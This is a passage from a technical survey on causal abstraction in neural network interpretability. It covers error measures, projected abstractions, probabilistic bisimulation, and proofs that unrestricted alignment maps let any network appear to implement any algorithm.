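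*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) does not accept the requirement, because its framework takes probabilities as the basic objects, with no underlying equations, and so has no separate background distribution to vary. That framework may suit a climate or an economy, whose mechanisms nobody can inspect directly. In a neural network, the weights are known and the researcher chooses the inputs, so changing the input distribution is meaningful and easy.

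### Observational, interventional and counterfactual agreement

Researchers who study causation sort questions about a model into three levels. In an observational question, we ask how likely Y is when we see that X is 1. In an interventional question, we ask how likely Y is when we set X to 1. In a counterfactual question, we ask what Y would have been if X had been 1, given that X was 0 and we know the value Y took. The answers at one level do not in general determine the answers at the next.

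*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) defines agreement separately for each question. The high-level model agrees with the low-level one on a question if the high-level model's probability for an answer equals the total probability of all the low-level answers that translate into that answer. A high-level model can therefore be a good abstraction for some questions but not others.

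Their example is a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half the patients are wealthy, and wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses. A wealthy patient who takes both has a 90% chance of recovery, and everyone else has a 10% chance. About 94% of those who take both doses are wealthy, so 85.3% of them recover. But if doctors gave both doses to everyone, only 50% would recover. A high-level model could merge the two doses into one treatment, leave out wealth, and give treated patients an 85.3% chance of recovery. It would give the correct observational probabilities for treatment and recovery, but it would greatly overestimate how many patients would recover if doctors treated everyone.

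The same comparison gives a measure of error on each rung. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) compute the distribution of one set of high-level variables given another, first by computing it in the low-level model and translating the result, then by translating first and computing it in the high-level model. The error is the largest distance between the two results over all choices of variables. "Given" means observed on the first rung and set by intervention on the second. They don't cover the third rung, but we can extend the measure to it by comparing the joint distribution of the values that Y would take under different interventions.

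The table applies this to the examples, with X as a fair coin in the first two rows. The distance is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same event.

| Low-level model | High-level model | Observational error | Interventional error | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X XOR U, U is 1 with probability 0.5 | Y is a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X XOR U, U is 1 with probability 0.9 | Y is a fair coin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
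| Drug in two doses, with wealth | One treatment, without wealth | 0 | 0.353 | At least 0.353 |

The counterfactual error of 1 in the first row arises, for example, when X and Y were both 0. In the low-level model, U must then have been 0, so Y would certainly have been 1 if X had been 1, whereas in the high-level model Y would certainly have stayed 0. Xia and Bareinboim show that agreement on all three rungs coincides with constructive abstraction, the criterion that gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level ones.

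Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same input again with one part of the network changed, whereas nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Interchange interventions do this, and IIA checks the answer for each pair of inputs, so such a test on the pair-comparing network would expose the mistake about B2. Comparing only overall frequencies discards the results of individual runs. If the high-level model has its own random variables, however, checking single runs requires a coupling, which is a rule for matching the model's random outcomes with the network's runs.

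### Measuring how far two models disagree

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is useful even though real gases deviate from it. Their measure starts with a distance between high-level states, which the researcher chooses to suit the purpose. Someone who doesn't care about errors in one variable can give it a weight of zero. For deterministic models, the error is then

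max over i and u of distance(τ(L's state under i and u), H's state under ω(i) and τ_U(u))

where i is a permitted intervention, u is a setting of the background variables, and τ_U translates such settings. The researcher uses whichever τ_U makes the error smallest. The error is zero exactly when H is a τ-abstraction of L.

For probabilistic models, one criterion averages the distance over the settings u, weighted by their probability, but still takes the maximum over interventions. If only large errors matter, one can instead use the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, again for the worst intervention. A third version also averages over the different low-level ways of carrying out one high-level intervention. For example, one could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does that. The researcher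 can give such cases a low probability, so that they hardly affect the error.

Beckers and colleagues state that the error in the probabilistic version is zero exactly when the interventional distributions agree, but the coin example is a counterexample. Their formula pairs each low-level background setting with a high-level one. Whatever the pairing, the high-level Y has the same value whether we fix X at 0 or at 1, while the low-level Y flips. So in every setting the models disagree for exactly one of the two values of X. If states that differ are at distance 1, the average errors for the two interventions add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2, even though all the distributions agree. The formula measures something closer to agreement between mechanisms, which is arguably what one wants for a neural network.

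Another approach, which Rischel proposed in 2020, does compare distributions. It uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them. Rischel and Weichwald (2021) developed it further in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. For each high-level intervention, they choose a corresponding low-level intervention, at random if there are several, run the low-level model and translate the result. They then compare the resulting distribution with the high-level model's own. The error is the largest distance between these two distributions over all high-level interventions.

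The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much two distributions differ. If someone flips a fair coin to decide which distribution to draw from and shows you only the value drawn, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average number of bits of information that value gives you about the coin. The distance is the square root of the divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same value. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) applies it to a toy model in which smoking raises the probability of cancer from 12% to 62%. A high-level model in which the probabilities are 20% and 70% has an error of about 0.077 with natural logarithms, or 0.093 in bits.

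The main advantage of this distance is that if we simplify a model in two steps, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. This is useful in interpretability, where a researcher may first simplify a network and then describe the simplified version as an algorithm. Other common measures of the difference between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lack this property. Rischel and Weichwald take a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature, and remove the influence of first one and then the other. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 for the intervention that sets both machines to their highest setting, but the total is 1.52. With their own measure, the errors are 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

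They also object to making the researcher choose a distance between states, because this means deciding how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether it is a good variable. If the model's purpose is already clear, they argue, one can simply test how well the model serves it. But when distances between states are ignored, small and large errors can score the same. If the true temperature is certain to be 20 degrees, predicting 21 and predicting 90 both get the maximum Jensen–Shannon distance of 1.

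All of these measures have a more serious limitation when the researcher can choose the high-level model. Zennaro and colleagues point out that a model with one variable and one possible value has zero error, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. They propose adding a penalty for lost information, which measures how poorly one can reconstruct the low-level distribution from the high-level one. In the smoking example, a model that leaves out environmental stress but is otherwise exact has zero error and an information loss of about 0.44. The researcher decides how much weight to give the penalty, so which abstraction is best also depends on that choice.

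The choice between worst-case and average error can change which high-level model ranks as better. Suppose one model is exactly right for 999 of 1,000 interventions and completely wrong for the other. Its worst-case error is 1 and its average error is 0.001. A second model that is off by 0.01 on every intervention has a worst-case and average error of 0.01, so it ranks better by worst-case error but worse by average error.

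IIA takes the average, and the mixed measure of Beckers and colleagues falls between the average and the worst case. Under the mixed measure, an intervention that fails on one of 1,000 equally likely inputs has an error of 0.001, but an intervention that fails on every input makes the overall error 1, however many others succeed.

One clear failure refutes the claim that the worst-case error is below 0.5, but it barely affects the claim that the average error is below 0.05. To check the second claim, a researcher has to estimate the average from a sample. The average also depends on how often the test includes each intervention. If half of the tests used the one intervention that fails, the first model's average error would be 0.5.

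### When merged values have different effects

Total cholesterol shows a problem that no choice of distance can solve: "raise total cholesterol" does not describe one definite intervention. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement that it violates the abstract invariance condition. If τ merges two low-level values into one high-level value, the two must have the same effects on everything later, as seen at the high level. In symbols, if τ(v1) = τ(v2), then

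τ_C(f(v1, u)) = τ_C(f(v2, u))

for every background setting u and every high-level variable C, where f is the low-level mechanism for C's group of variables and τ_C translates its result. The merging of (1,0) and (0,1) in the example network meets this condition.

Many useful simplifications violate this condition. Xia and Bareinboim note that any method that compresses data violates it if the lost information matters later. Their running example has two insurance companies and three plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, so an analyst may want to record only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. But then the intervention "give the customer a cheap plan" could result in an approval rate of 90% (plan 1) or 10% (plan 2).

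Projected abstractions, which they introduce for such cases, treat the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level ones. The probabilities come from how often each low-level value normally occurs. The first company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so a cheap plan there is plan 1 with probability 0.8. The approval rate is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

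At the second company the two percentages are reversed, and the rate is 0.26. Formally, each variable splits into a part that the high-level model keeps (whether the plan is cheap or expensive) and a hidden part (which cheap plan it is). The hidden part becomes a random background variable.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that their procedure builds a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on all three rungs for any τ that groups variables and merges their values, provided the groups have no cyclic dependencies. In the coin example, hiding U gives Y = X XOR noise. Changing X then correctly flips Y for any given value of the noise, which it fails to do in the model where Y ignores X.

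The high-level model achieves this agreement by including a direct causal link from company to approval, because knowing the company helps to tell which cheap plan the customer has. In the low-level insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The high-level model's probabilities also depend on the current mix of plans. If the first company started selling plans 1 and 2 equally often, its approval rate for cheap plans would fall from 0.74 to 0.5, even though the chance of approval under each plan would stay the same.

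For a neural network, that mix comes from the input distribution, so a projected abstraction that is exact on one set of inputs can be wrong on another. Because the procedure works for any way of merging values, finding a projected abstraction with certain variables is no evidence that the network uses those variables. For example, merging all the states of the first pair's hidden units into a single value still gives a model that agrees on every rung, with random noise in place of the first comparison. A researcher can refute only a more specific claim, such as one that states the high-level mechanisms, the probabilities of the hidden parts and the inputs to which they apply.

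## Criteria that link states by a relation

A function maps each network state to one model state, or to at most one if the function is partial. A relation is a set of pairs of one network state and one model state, so a network state can appear in several pairs or in none. The test requires the two states in every pair to give the same answer and to lead to states that are also paired with each other.

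In the example network, (h1, h2) = (0,0) whenever the first pair matches, whether both objects are 0 or both are 1. Suppose a high-level model records the pair as 00, 01, 10 or 11. A function from hidden units to model states would have to map (0,0) to either 00 or 11, and the choice would be arbitrary. A relation can link (0,0) to both, and it meets the criterion because the model gives the same output for 00 as for 11.

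Like a partial function, a relation can leave out a state such as (1,1), which no input of 0s and 1s produces. Each extra link makes the claim stronger, because it adds another condition that must hold. If a researcher links (1,1) to both "match" and "differ" because its meaning is unclear, the test fails. When the second pair matches, the network goes from (1,1) to "different", which contradicts the link to "match".

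Relations are more useful when the high-level model leaves some choices open. For example, a model might require "same" if both pairs match and "different" if exactly one does, but allow either answer if neither matches. The original circuit failed on real-valued inputs because the network sometimes outputs "different" when neither pair matches. This more permissive model holds for all real inputs. If both pairs match, the output is 0, and if only the second does, the output is 0.01a, which is above 0.

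The equation for exact transformation doesn't apply to such a model because it has no single resulting state. We can instead require that every step the network takes corresponds to a step the model permits, which computer scientists call simulation. Bisimulation also requires that the network can take every step the model permits. The open model fails bisimulation because the network gives only one answer from any particular state. The more the model permits, the easier simulation is to satisfy, and a model that permits either answer on every input cannot be refuted.

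### Probabilistic bisimulation

A Markov chain is a set of states in which each state has a probability distribution over the next state. A labelled Markov chain also gives each state a label, which is the part an observer sees. Kemeny and Snell studied when one can merge, or lump, a Markov chain's states without changing its behavior. Larsen and Skou (1991) adapted the idea to labelled systems as probabilistic bisimulation.

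Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, define it with couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs, in which the first members follow one distribution and the second members follow the other. Let R be an equivalence relation, meaning that it sorts the states into separate groups and links all states within a group. R is a probabilistic bisimulation if, for every two linked states s and t:

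1. s and t have the same label.
2. Some coupling of their next-state distributions puts all its probability on pairs that R links.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation links them. To compare two systems, such as a network and a model, one treats them as separate parts of a single chain and checks whether their starting states are bisimilar.

Take a chain with three states. The label of s1 and s2 is "running" and that of s3 is "finished". Both s1 and s2 move to s3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise stay where they are, and s3 never changes. Let R link s1 with s2. The coupling is:

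(s3, s3) with probability 0.3, and (s1, s2) with probability 0.7

R links both pairs, so we can merge s1 and s2 into one running state that finishes with probability 0.3. Larsen and Skou's own definition gives the same result without couplings. It requires linked states to have the same total probability of moving into each group, which here is 0.7 for the running group and 0.3 for the finished one. How the probability is divided within a group doesn't matter, so the merging would still be exact if s1 stayed put with probability 0.2 and moved to s2 with probability 0.5.

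If s2 instead finishes with probability 0.4, a coupling can put at most 0.3 on (s3, s3), so at least 0.1 must go to (s1, s3), whose labels differ. The states s1 and s2 can no longer be merged exactly, but they still match to within a tolerance of 0.1. A merged state that finishes with probability 0.3 is wrong by 0.1 for s2, while one that finishes with probability 0.35 is wrong by 0.05 for both s1 and s2.

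These errors are for a single step, and they can build up over a run. Fatmi and colleagues use a distance equal to the smallest probability, over all couplings, that two runs ever reach states with different labels. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) adopts the coupling definition of bisimulation because it fits this distance well. At each step in the altered chain, both runs finish together with probability 0.3, only the run from s2 finishes with probability 0.1, and neither finishes with probability 0.6. The distance is the probability that the run from s2 finishes alone before both finish together, which is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

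The error can build up much more than this. If one state never finishes and another finishes with probability 0.001 at each step, the error per step is only 0.001, but the distance between them is 1 because the second state is certain to finish eventually. Fatmi and colleagues therefore propose a robust version of bisimilarity, which requires a coupling under which the two runs are certain to end up in the same state. The original s1 and s2 satisfy this because their runs can reach s3 together. A program that writes text by repeatedly drawing a word from a language model's output is also a Markov chain, whose state is the text so far, and a small error per word may become a large one over a long text.

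A relation can also express approximate matches that no function can. If we add a running state s4 that finishes with probability 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 links s2 to both s1 and s4, but it doesn't link s1 to s4, since their probabilities differ by 0.2. No grouping of the three states agrees with these links. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of handling this. In the standard version, the tolerances add up along a series of links, as they do here, but the links don't produce a merged model. Other versions require an equivalence relation and do produce a merged model, but their tolerances no longer add up, and they can treat two exactly bisimilar chains as different. Checking some of these versions is also NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, whereas exact bisimilarity is quick to compute.

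### Labels and the coarsest grouping

How much the definition rules out depends mostly on the labels. If every state has the same label, the relation that links every state to every state is a bisimulation, because it includes every pair that a coupling could produce. The whole chain then merges into a single state. This is the same loophole as the high-level model with one variable and one value.

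For a given chain and labels, there is exactly one coarsest bisimulation, which merges as many states as possible. Any two bisimulations, R1 and R2, can be combined by merging two states whenever a series of links from either relation connects them. Each new group is a union of R1 groups and also a union of R2 groups. States that R1 links have the same probability of moving into each R1 group, and therefore into each new group. The same is true of states that R2 links, so the combined relation is also a bisimulation, and it merges at least as much as R1 or R2. Combining all the bisimulations this way gives the coarsest one.

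This uniqueness is an advantage, since many incompatible models can pass other criteria, but the result reveals little about how a network computes its answer. Suppose we treat the example network as a chain from the input through the two hidden layers to the output, and label each state with its layer and, for outputs, the answer. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first hidden layer has nine possible states. The coarsest bisimulation merges the five that lead to "same" into one state and the four that lead to "different" into another. The quotient, or chain of merged states, has two states per layer and only carries the answer forward. The original and regrouped circuits, treated the same way, have identical quotients, so bisimulation on ordinary runs can't tell them apart, although a single interchange intervention could.

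We can include interventions by treating each one as another kind of step, such as "set the first pair's units to a matching state", and requiring linked states to respond to it in the same way. Suppose both pairs match in one hidden state and neither pair matches in another. Both states lead to "same". But if we set the first pair to "match", the answer stays "same" for the first state and becomes "different" for the second, so the two states can't be merged. With interventions on the first pair included, the nine hidden states form four groups, according to which pairs match.

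The four groups could be the four combinations of B1 and B2, or those of E1 and E2 in the rival circuit M*, where E1 records whether the first pair matches and E2 already holds the answer. The quotient has states and steps but no variables, so it fits both descriptions equally well. A researcher who wants to claim that the network computes B2 has to add the variables, and can do so in more than one way.

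### Belle's link between worlds

Belle (2020), in *Abstracting Probabilistic Models*, treats the low-level and high-level models as theories, which are sets of logical sentences with weights that determine probabilities. A world is an assignment of true or false to every basic statement. The researcher translates each basic high-level statement into a low-level formula, whereas a state map goes from the low level to the high level. A high-level world and a low-level world are linked if every basic high-level statement is true in the high-level world exactly when its translation is true in the low-level world.

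Belle's main example is a university database. A course is easy with probability 0.7, medium with probability 0.1 and hard with probability 0.2. A student with a low IQ gets a 7, 8, 9 or 10 in an easy course, each with probability 0.25, and a 5, 6, 7 or 8 in any other course, again with equal probability. The high-level theory merges medium and hard into "not easy" and groups the grades into bad (5 or 6), OK (7 or 8) and good (9 or 10). In this theory, a student with a low IQ is equally likely to get an OK or a good grade in an easy course, and equally likely to get a bad or an OK grade in any other course.

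An abstraction is sound if every low-level world has a linked high-level world. Anything certain in the high-level theory is then also certain in the low-level one. Suppose computer science courses involve programming and physics courses involve fieldwork. A theory that merges both subjects into "science" and keeps both rules wrongly implies that every science course involves both programming and fieldwork, so it is unsound.

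An abstraction is complete if every high-level world has a linked low-level world, so anything possible in the high-level theory is also possible in the low-level one. If the low-level theory includes the fact that a course is hard but the high-level theory omits difficulty, the abstraction may be incomplete, because the high-level theory could allow the student a good grade that the low-level theory rules out.

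The strongest version, a weighted exact abstraction, is sound and complete and also gives every high-level statement the same probability as its translation. Matching probabilities alone does not guarantee that every high-level world has a low-level counterpart. For example, one can add a statement q to the high-level theory, translate it into a contradiction and give it probability 0. All the probabilities still match, but the high-level worlds in which q is true have no low-level counterpart. Belle sees a practical reason to require the links as well. People often re-estimate probabilities from new data, and the links remain valid when the probabilities change. For a neural network, a new input distribution would change the probabilities.

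Belle defines the link between worlds as a relation, but it is a function from low-level worlds to high-level ones. A low-level world determines whether the translation of each basic high-level statement is true, so it can be linked to at most one high-level world. Soundness means that this function is defined for every low-level world, and completeness means that every high-level world has some low-level world mapped to it. A weighted exact abstraction is therefore a state map τ whose pushforward equals the high-level distribution. The framework covers only observations, not interventions, so a theory with the right probabilities passes even if it would wrongly predict the effect of changing a variable.

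Belle also claims that if the translations of different basic statements have no low-level statements in common, it is enough to test the probability of each basic statement separately. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the statements were independent, and without independence the result is false. Suppose we run the example network only on inputs in which both pairs match or both differ, each half the time. A high-level theory in which B1 and B2 are independent and each true with probability 1/2 passes this test, because both probabilities are correct and the translations refer to different hidden units. But the theory gives "both pairs match" a probability of 1/4, when the correct value is 1/2.

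### Relating interventions upward and downward

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, keep the state map τ as a function and concentrate on how to pair up the questions that one can ask of the two models. They call these questions queries. An intervention is one kind of query, with an input and a resulting output. A low-level query Q_L and a high-level query Q_H are consistent if

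τ(Q_L(x)) = Q_H(τ(x))

for every low-level input x. Lorenz and Tull use category theory, which lets them state this rule once for deterministic, probabilistic and even quantum models.

A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level query. In the example, it maps "fix B1 at a value to be supplied" to "fix h1 and h2 at values to be supplied". An upward abstraction maps low-level queries with specific values to high-level ones. It maps both "fix (h1, h2) at (1,0)" and "fix (h1, h2) at (0,1)" to "fix B1 at 0". Some low-level queries may have no high-level counterpart, but every high-level query must have at least one low-level counterpart. Exact transformation is an upward abstraction. Constructive abstraction is downward, and supplying specific values turns it into an upward one. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental, although earlier work on causal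 abstraction used the upward form.

Letting a low-level query correspond to several high-level queries at once would add nothing if the match has to be exact. Suppose Q_L is consistent with two high-level queries. By the rule above, both give the same result on τ(x) for every x. Since τ reaches every high-level input, the two queries agree on all inputs and differ only in name.

Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter criterion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism must correspond to a definite part of the low-level model. In the example, the circuit's last XNOR gate corresponds to the part of the network from the first hidden layer to the output. They prove that a constructive abstraction between deterministic models is mechanism-level exactly when every path in the network that leads to one variable's group of units from another variable's group passes through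 the groups of the first variable's direct causes.

The example network satisfies the condition because every path from the inputs to the output goes through at least one of h1 to h4. If we add two units that each copy x1, and the output adds one copy and subtracts the other, the copies cancel, so the circuit is still a constructive abstraction of the network. But the new paths from x1 to the output bypass h1 to h4, so the circuit is no longer a mechanism-level abstraction. The stricter criterion therefore rejects some networks that respond correctly to every intervention on the chosen groups. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many practical cases satisfy it.

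### When a relation adds something

Exact bisimulation often reduces to a function. If a network state is bisimilar to two model states, those two are also bisimilar to each other and can be merged. If the model has no redundant states of this kind, each network state is linked to at most one model state. The model that distinguished 00 from 11 needed a relation only because that distinction no longer affected the answer. Relations that don't reduce to functions arise when the criterion allows a tolerance, as with s1, s2 and s4, or requires a match in only one direction, as with the model that permits either answer.

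Bisimulation is stricter than comparing distributions over observed sequences. In the earlier example, Y = X XOR U, where X and U are both fair coins, and the high-level model makes Y a fair coin independent of X. If both chains show X and then Y, with U hidden in the low-level state, each of the four possible sequences has probability 1/4 in both chains. But once X and U are both 0, the low-level chain is certain to show Y = 0, while the high-level chain still shows Y = 1 with probability 1/2. The two chains are therefore not bisimilar, so bisimulation detects the difference without any intervention.

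Bisimulation on ordinary runs constrains intermediate variables less than constructive abstraction does, since it allows the regrouped circuit. Adding interventions makes bisimulation stricter, but the researcher then has to choose which units to intervene on, as with constructive abstraction.

Researchers have used bisimulation to make neural networks smaller, but they have hardly tested relational criteria as a way to judge what algorithm a network implements. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) links units within one network and merges them. The smaller network gives matching outputs for any input that assigns equal values to merged input units. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) measures the error between two networks as the largest difference between their outputs on the same input, to guarantee that a compressed network stays close to the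 original. This error depends only on outputs, so it is zero for two networks that compute the same answers through different intermediate steps.

Belle's framework and Lorenz and Tull's come with proofs and small worked examples, but Lorenz and Tull leave approximate matching to future work. Experiments on trained networks have relied almost entirely on state maps and interchange interventions. It is therefore unknown whether a relation with a tolerance would describe a trained network's ambiguous activations better than a function does.

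## Proofs that loose criteria let any network implement any algorithm

Philosophers worried about loose mappings long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. If Putnam was right, the claim that a brain implements some automaton is true but uninformative, because a rock implements that automaton too.

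### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's answer

The trick is to choose the mapping after the system has run. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, P and Q. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its temperature and the forces on it keep changing. Call its states at four successive moments r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define P as "r1 or r3" and Q as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through P, Q, P, Q. The same method works for any automaton and a run of any length. In 1990, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar under some description of its molecules.

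Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, replied that a system's causal structure has to mirror the formal structure of the computation. An automaton's rule covers every state it could be in, including states that a particular run never reaches. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, so they don't specify what would have happened if the rock had started in Q.

Chalmers (1996) acknowledges in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that adding these counterfactuals is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial that could have been set differently. Each combination of time and dial setting reliably leads to the next, and there are enough settings to start from every state of the automaton. The combinations can then be labeled to follow any automaton that takes no inputs, even in runs that never happen. Chalmers therefore works with automata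 whose state has several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, nevertheless defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system reproduces, for a limited time, the states that an automaton goes through on one input. The philosopher Shagrir argued that accounts like Chalmers's still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

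Constructive abstraction meets both of Chalmers's requirements, because interchange interventions test counterfactuals and each high-level variable has its own group of units. But distributed abstraction lets the researcher redefine the network's parts with an alignment map φ. If φ can be any invertible function, Putnam's problem returns, because the researcher can choose a φ that makes the network match almost any algorithm.

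### The theorem and its five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove this for input-restricted distributed abstraction, in which interventions only copy values that come from actual runs. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. A function with this property is called injective.
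3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer leads the rest of the network to that answer, without a tie. This is a form of surjectivity.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own unit, the order of the units respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit left over.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

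Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network. For each one, whatever its intermediate steps, some φ gives 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

The example network violates the second assumption because its hidden units are all 0 on both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). Swapping activations between those inputs could therefore refute the regrouped circuit, which compares the first object with the third (D1) and the second with the fourth (D2). No φ can change this result, because swapping identical activations has no effect in any coordinate system.

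Adding a fifth unit to each hidden layer removes this protection. The unit holds the input's number, x1 + 2·x2 + 4·x3 + 8·x4, so all 16 inputs now have different hidden states. The output doesn't depend on this unit, so the network still computes its answers as before.

### How the proof builds the map

We can now build a φ that makes the regrouped circuit pass. This φ maps the five units of the first hidden layer to five new coordinates. The first belongs to D1, the second to D2, and the other three to neither.

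On ordinary runs, let φ send the hidden state for input number k to (k, k, k, k, k). Every coordinate then identifies the whole input. We read D1 from the first coordinate by looking up the input with that number and computing XNOR(A1, A3). We read D2 from the second coordinate in the same way.

Swaps can produce combinations that no ordinary run produces. The base (0,0,0,0) is number 0 and the source (1,1,0,0) is number 3, so copying D1's coordinate from the source gives (3, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network can only continue from an actual hidden state, so the inverse of φ must map this combination to one, and we are free to choose which. After the swap, the regrouped circuit has D1 = 0 and D2 = 1 and answers "different". We therefore choose a hidden state from which the network also answers "different", such as h1 = 1, h2 = h3 = h4 = 0 and h5 = 16.5. The network then outputs 0.01, so the circuit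 passes the test it failed before.

There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to choose a base, a source for D1 and a source for D2. All three are the same input in 16 of these. We treat the other 4,080 as above, using a new value of h5 each time so that φ remains invertible. The regrouped circuit now passes every interchange intervention, although nothing in the network compares the first object with the third. Only our lookup table makes that comparison, and we filled it in by running the circuit.

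Sutter and colleagues do the same for networks in general, one layer at a time. If there are infinitely many inputs, the table is infinite, which is why countability matters. Across all inputs and earlier swaps, a layer can reach only countably many states, and the real numbers are uncountable, so each reachable state can have its own value in every coordinate. The third assumption provides at least one hidden state for each answer. Tiny changes in the activations hardly change the output probabilities, so uncountably many nearby states lead to the same answer, and there are always enough states to fill the table. The left-over coordinates carry the values of earlier variables forward to later layers.

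That last part requires more than different activations for different inputs. Later layers must also map different artificial states from the table to different activations, and a layer can separate all the inputs without doing this. For example, a ReLU layer might map many artificial states to the same vector of zeros. This gap matters only if the algorithm has variables in more than one layer, and it disappears if every layer is injective on all possible states.

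### Do real transformers meet the assumptions?

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, satisfy the first assumption, that the set of possible inputs is countable, because their inputs are finite strings from a finite vocabulary. Networks that take digital images also satisfy it, but networks whose inputs can be any real numbers do not.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for a transformer with random initial weights. Such a transformer keeps all its inputs apart, even though many of its components can map different values to the same result. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to trained models. Its proof treats the squared distance between the model's final states for any two different texts as a function of the weights. If the components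 are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One can construct weights that separate the two texts, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random weights separate the texts with probability one. The same holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can't map a set of weights with volume into a set without volume.

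Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same final state. They recovered the exact input text from the activations of a layer. Their proof does not cover activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, or quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a small set of values. The proof would also fail if two words had identical codes, but random initialization makes that practically impossible.

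Limited precision is a more general complication. On a real computer, one coordinate can't identify every input, so the proof fails as written. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word texts. But this doesn't make the loose criterion much safer to rely on. Ten such coordinates are enough to give every ten-word text its own code, a layer has hundreds or thousands of them, and any actual test uses a limited number of inputs.

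The third assumption can fail in language models because of the "softmax bottleneck". The vocabulary is much larger than the number of units in the last layer, so some words may not be the most probable under any state of that layer. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, cited by Sutter and colleagues, found that this seldom happens in practice. It matters even less for a particular task that the network solves, because if an answer is correct for some input, the ordinary run on that input already provides a state in each layer that leads to that answer, barring ties.

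The fourth assumption rules out more. An algorithm with 50 steps that must run in sequence needs 50 successive layers, so the theorem does not apply to a 32-layer model that runs once. But the researcher can often merge steps until the description fits. The fifth assumption is a problem because few models are right on every input, and a model that makes mistakes can't exactly match an algorithm that makes none. A researcher can get around this by limiting the claim to inputs the model gets right.

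So the theorem doesn't hold exactly for the models people use, but the unrestricted criterion still excludes little. Sutter and colleagues' experiments, described in a later section, reach high scores even where the fifth assumption fails. The proof depends on φ being unrestricted, so it doesn't extend to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues describe the φ in their proof as extreme overfitting, because building it requires complete information about the network and it may not be learnable from limited data.

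### When the prediction decides what counts as an intervention

With the lookup table, the result of every swap matches the algorithm's prediction. A researcher can get the same effect without a table by deciding after the experiments which ones count. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, with variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1. The data fit "B is A plus noise" and "A is half of B plus noise" equally well. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will not change.

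Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else that makes B equal 5 without changing A's distribution, and she declares her prediction confirmed. But no result could have counted against her, because if B caused A, setting B to 5 would raise the average of A to 2.5, and she would dismiss that too as a botched intervention.

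Sofia is applying the standard mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as fixing B if it gives B the right value, leaves the other mechanisms as the model specifies them and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues show that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts. Any model that fits data collected without interventions therefore predicts the result of every intervention correctly, and no experiment can refute it.

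One might hope to find a better reading, but four reasonable requirements lead straight back to this one:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
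- An action that creates dependencies missing from the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

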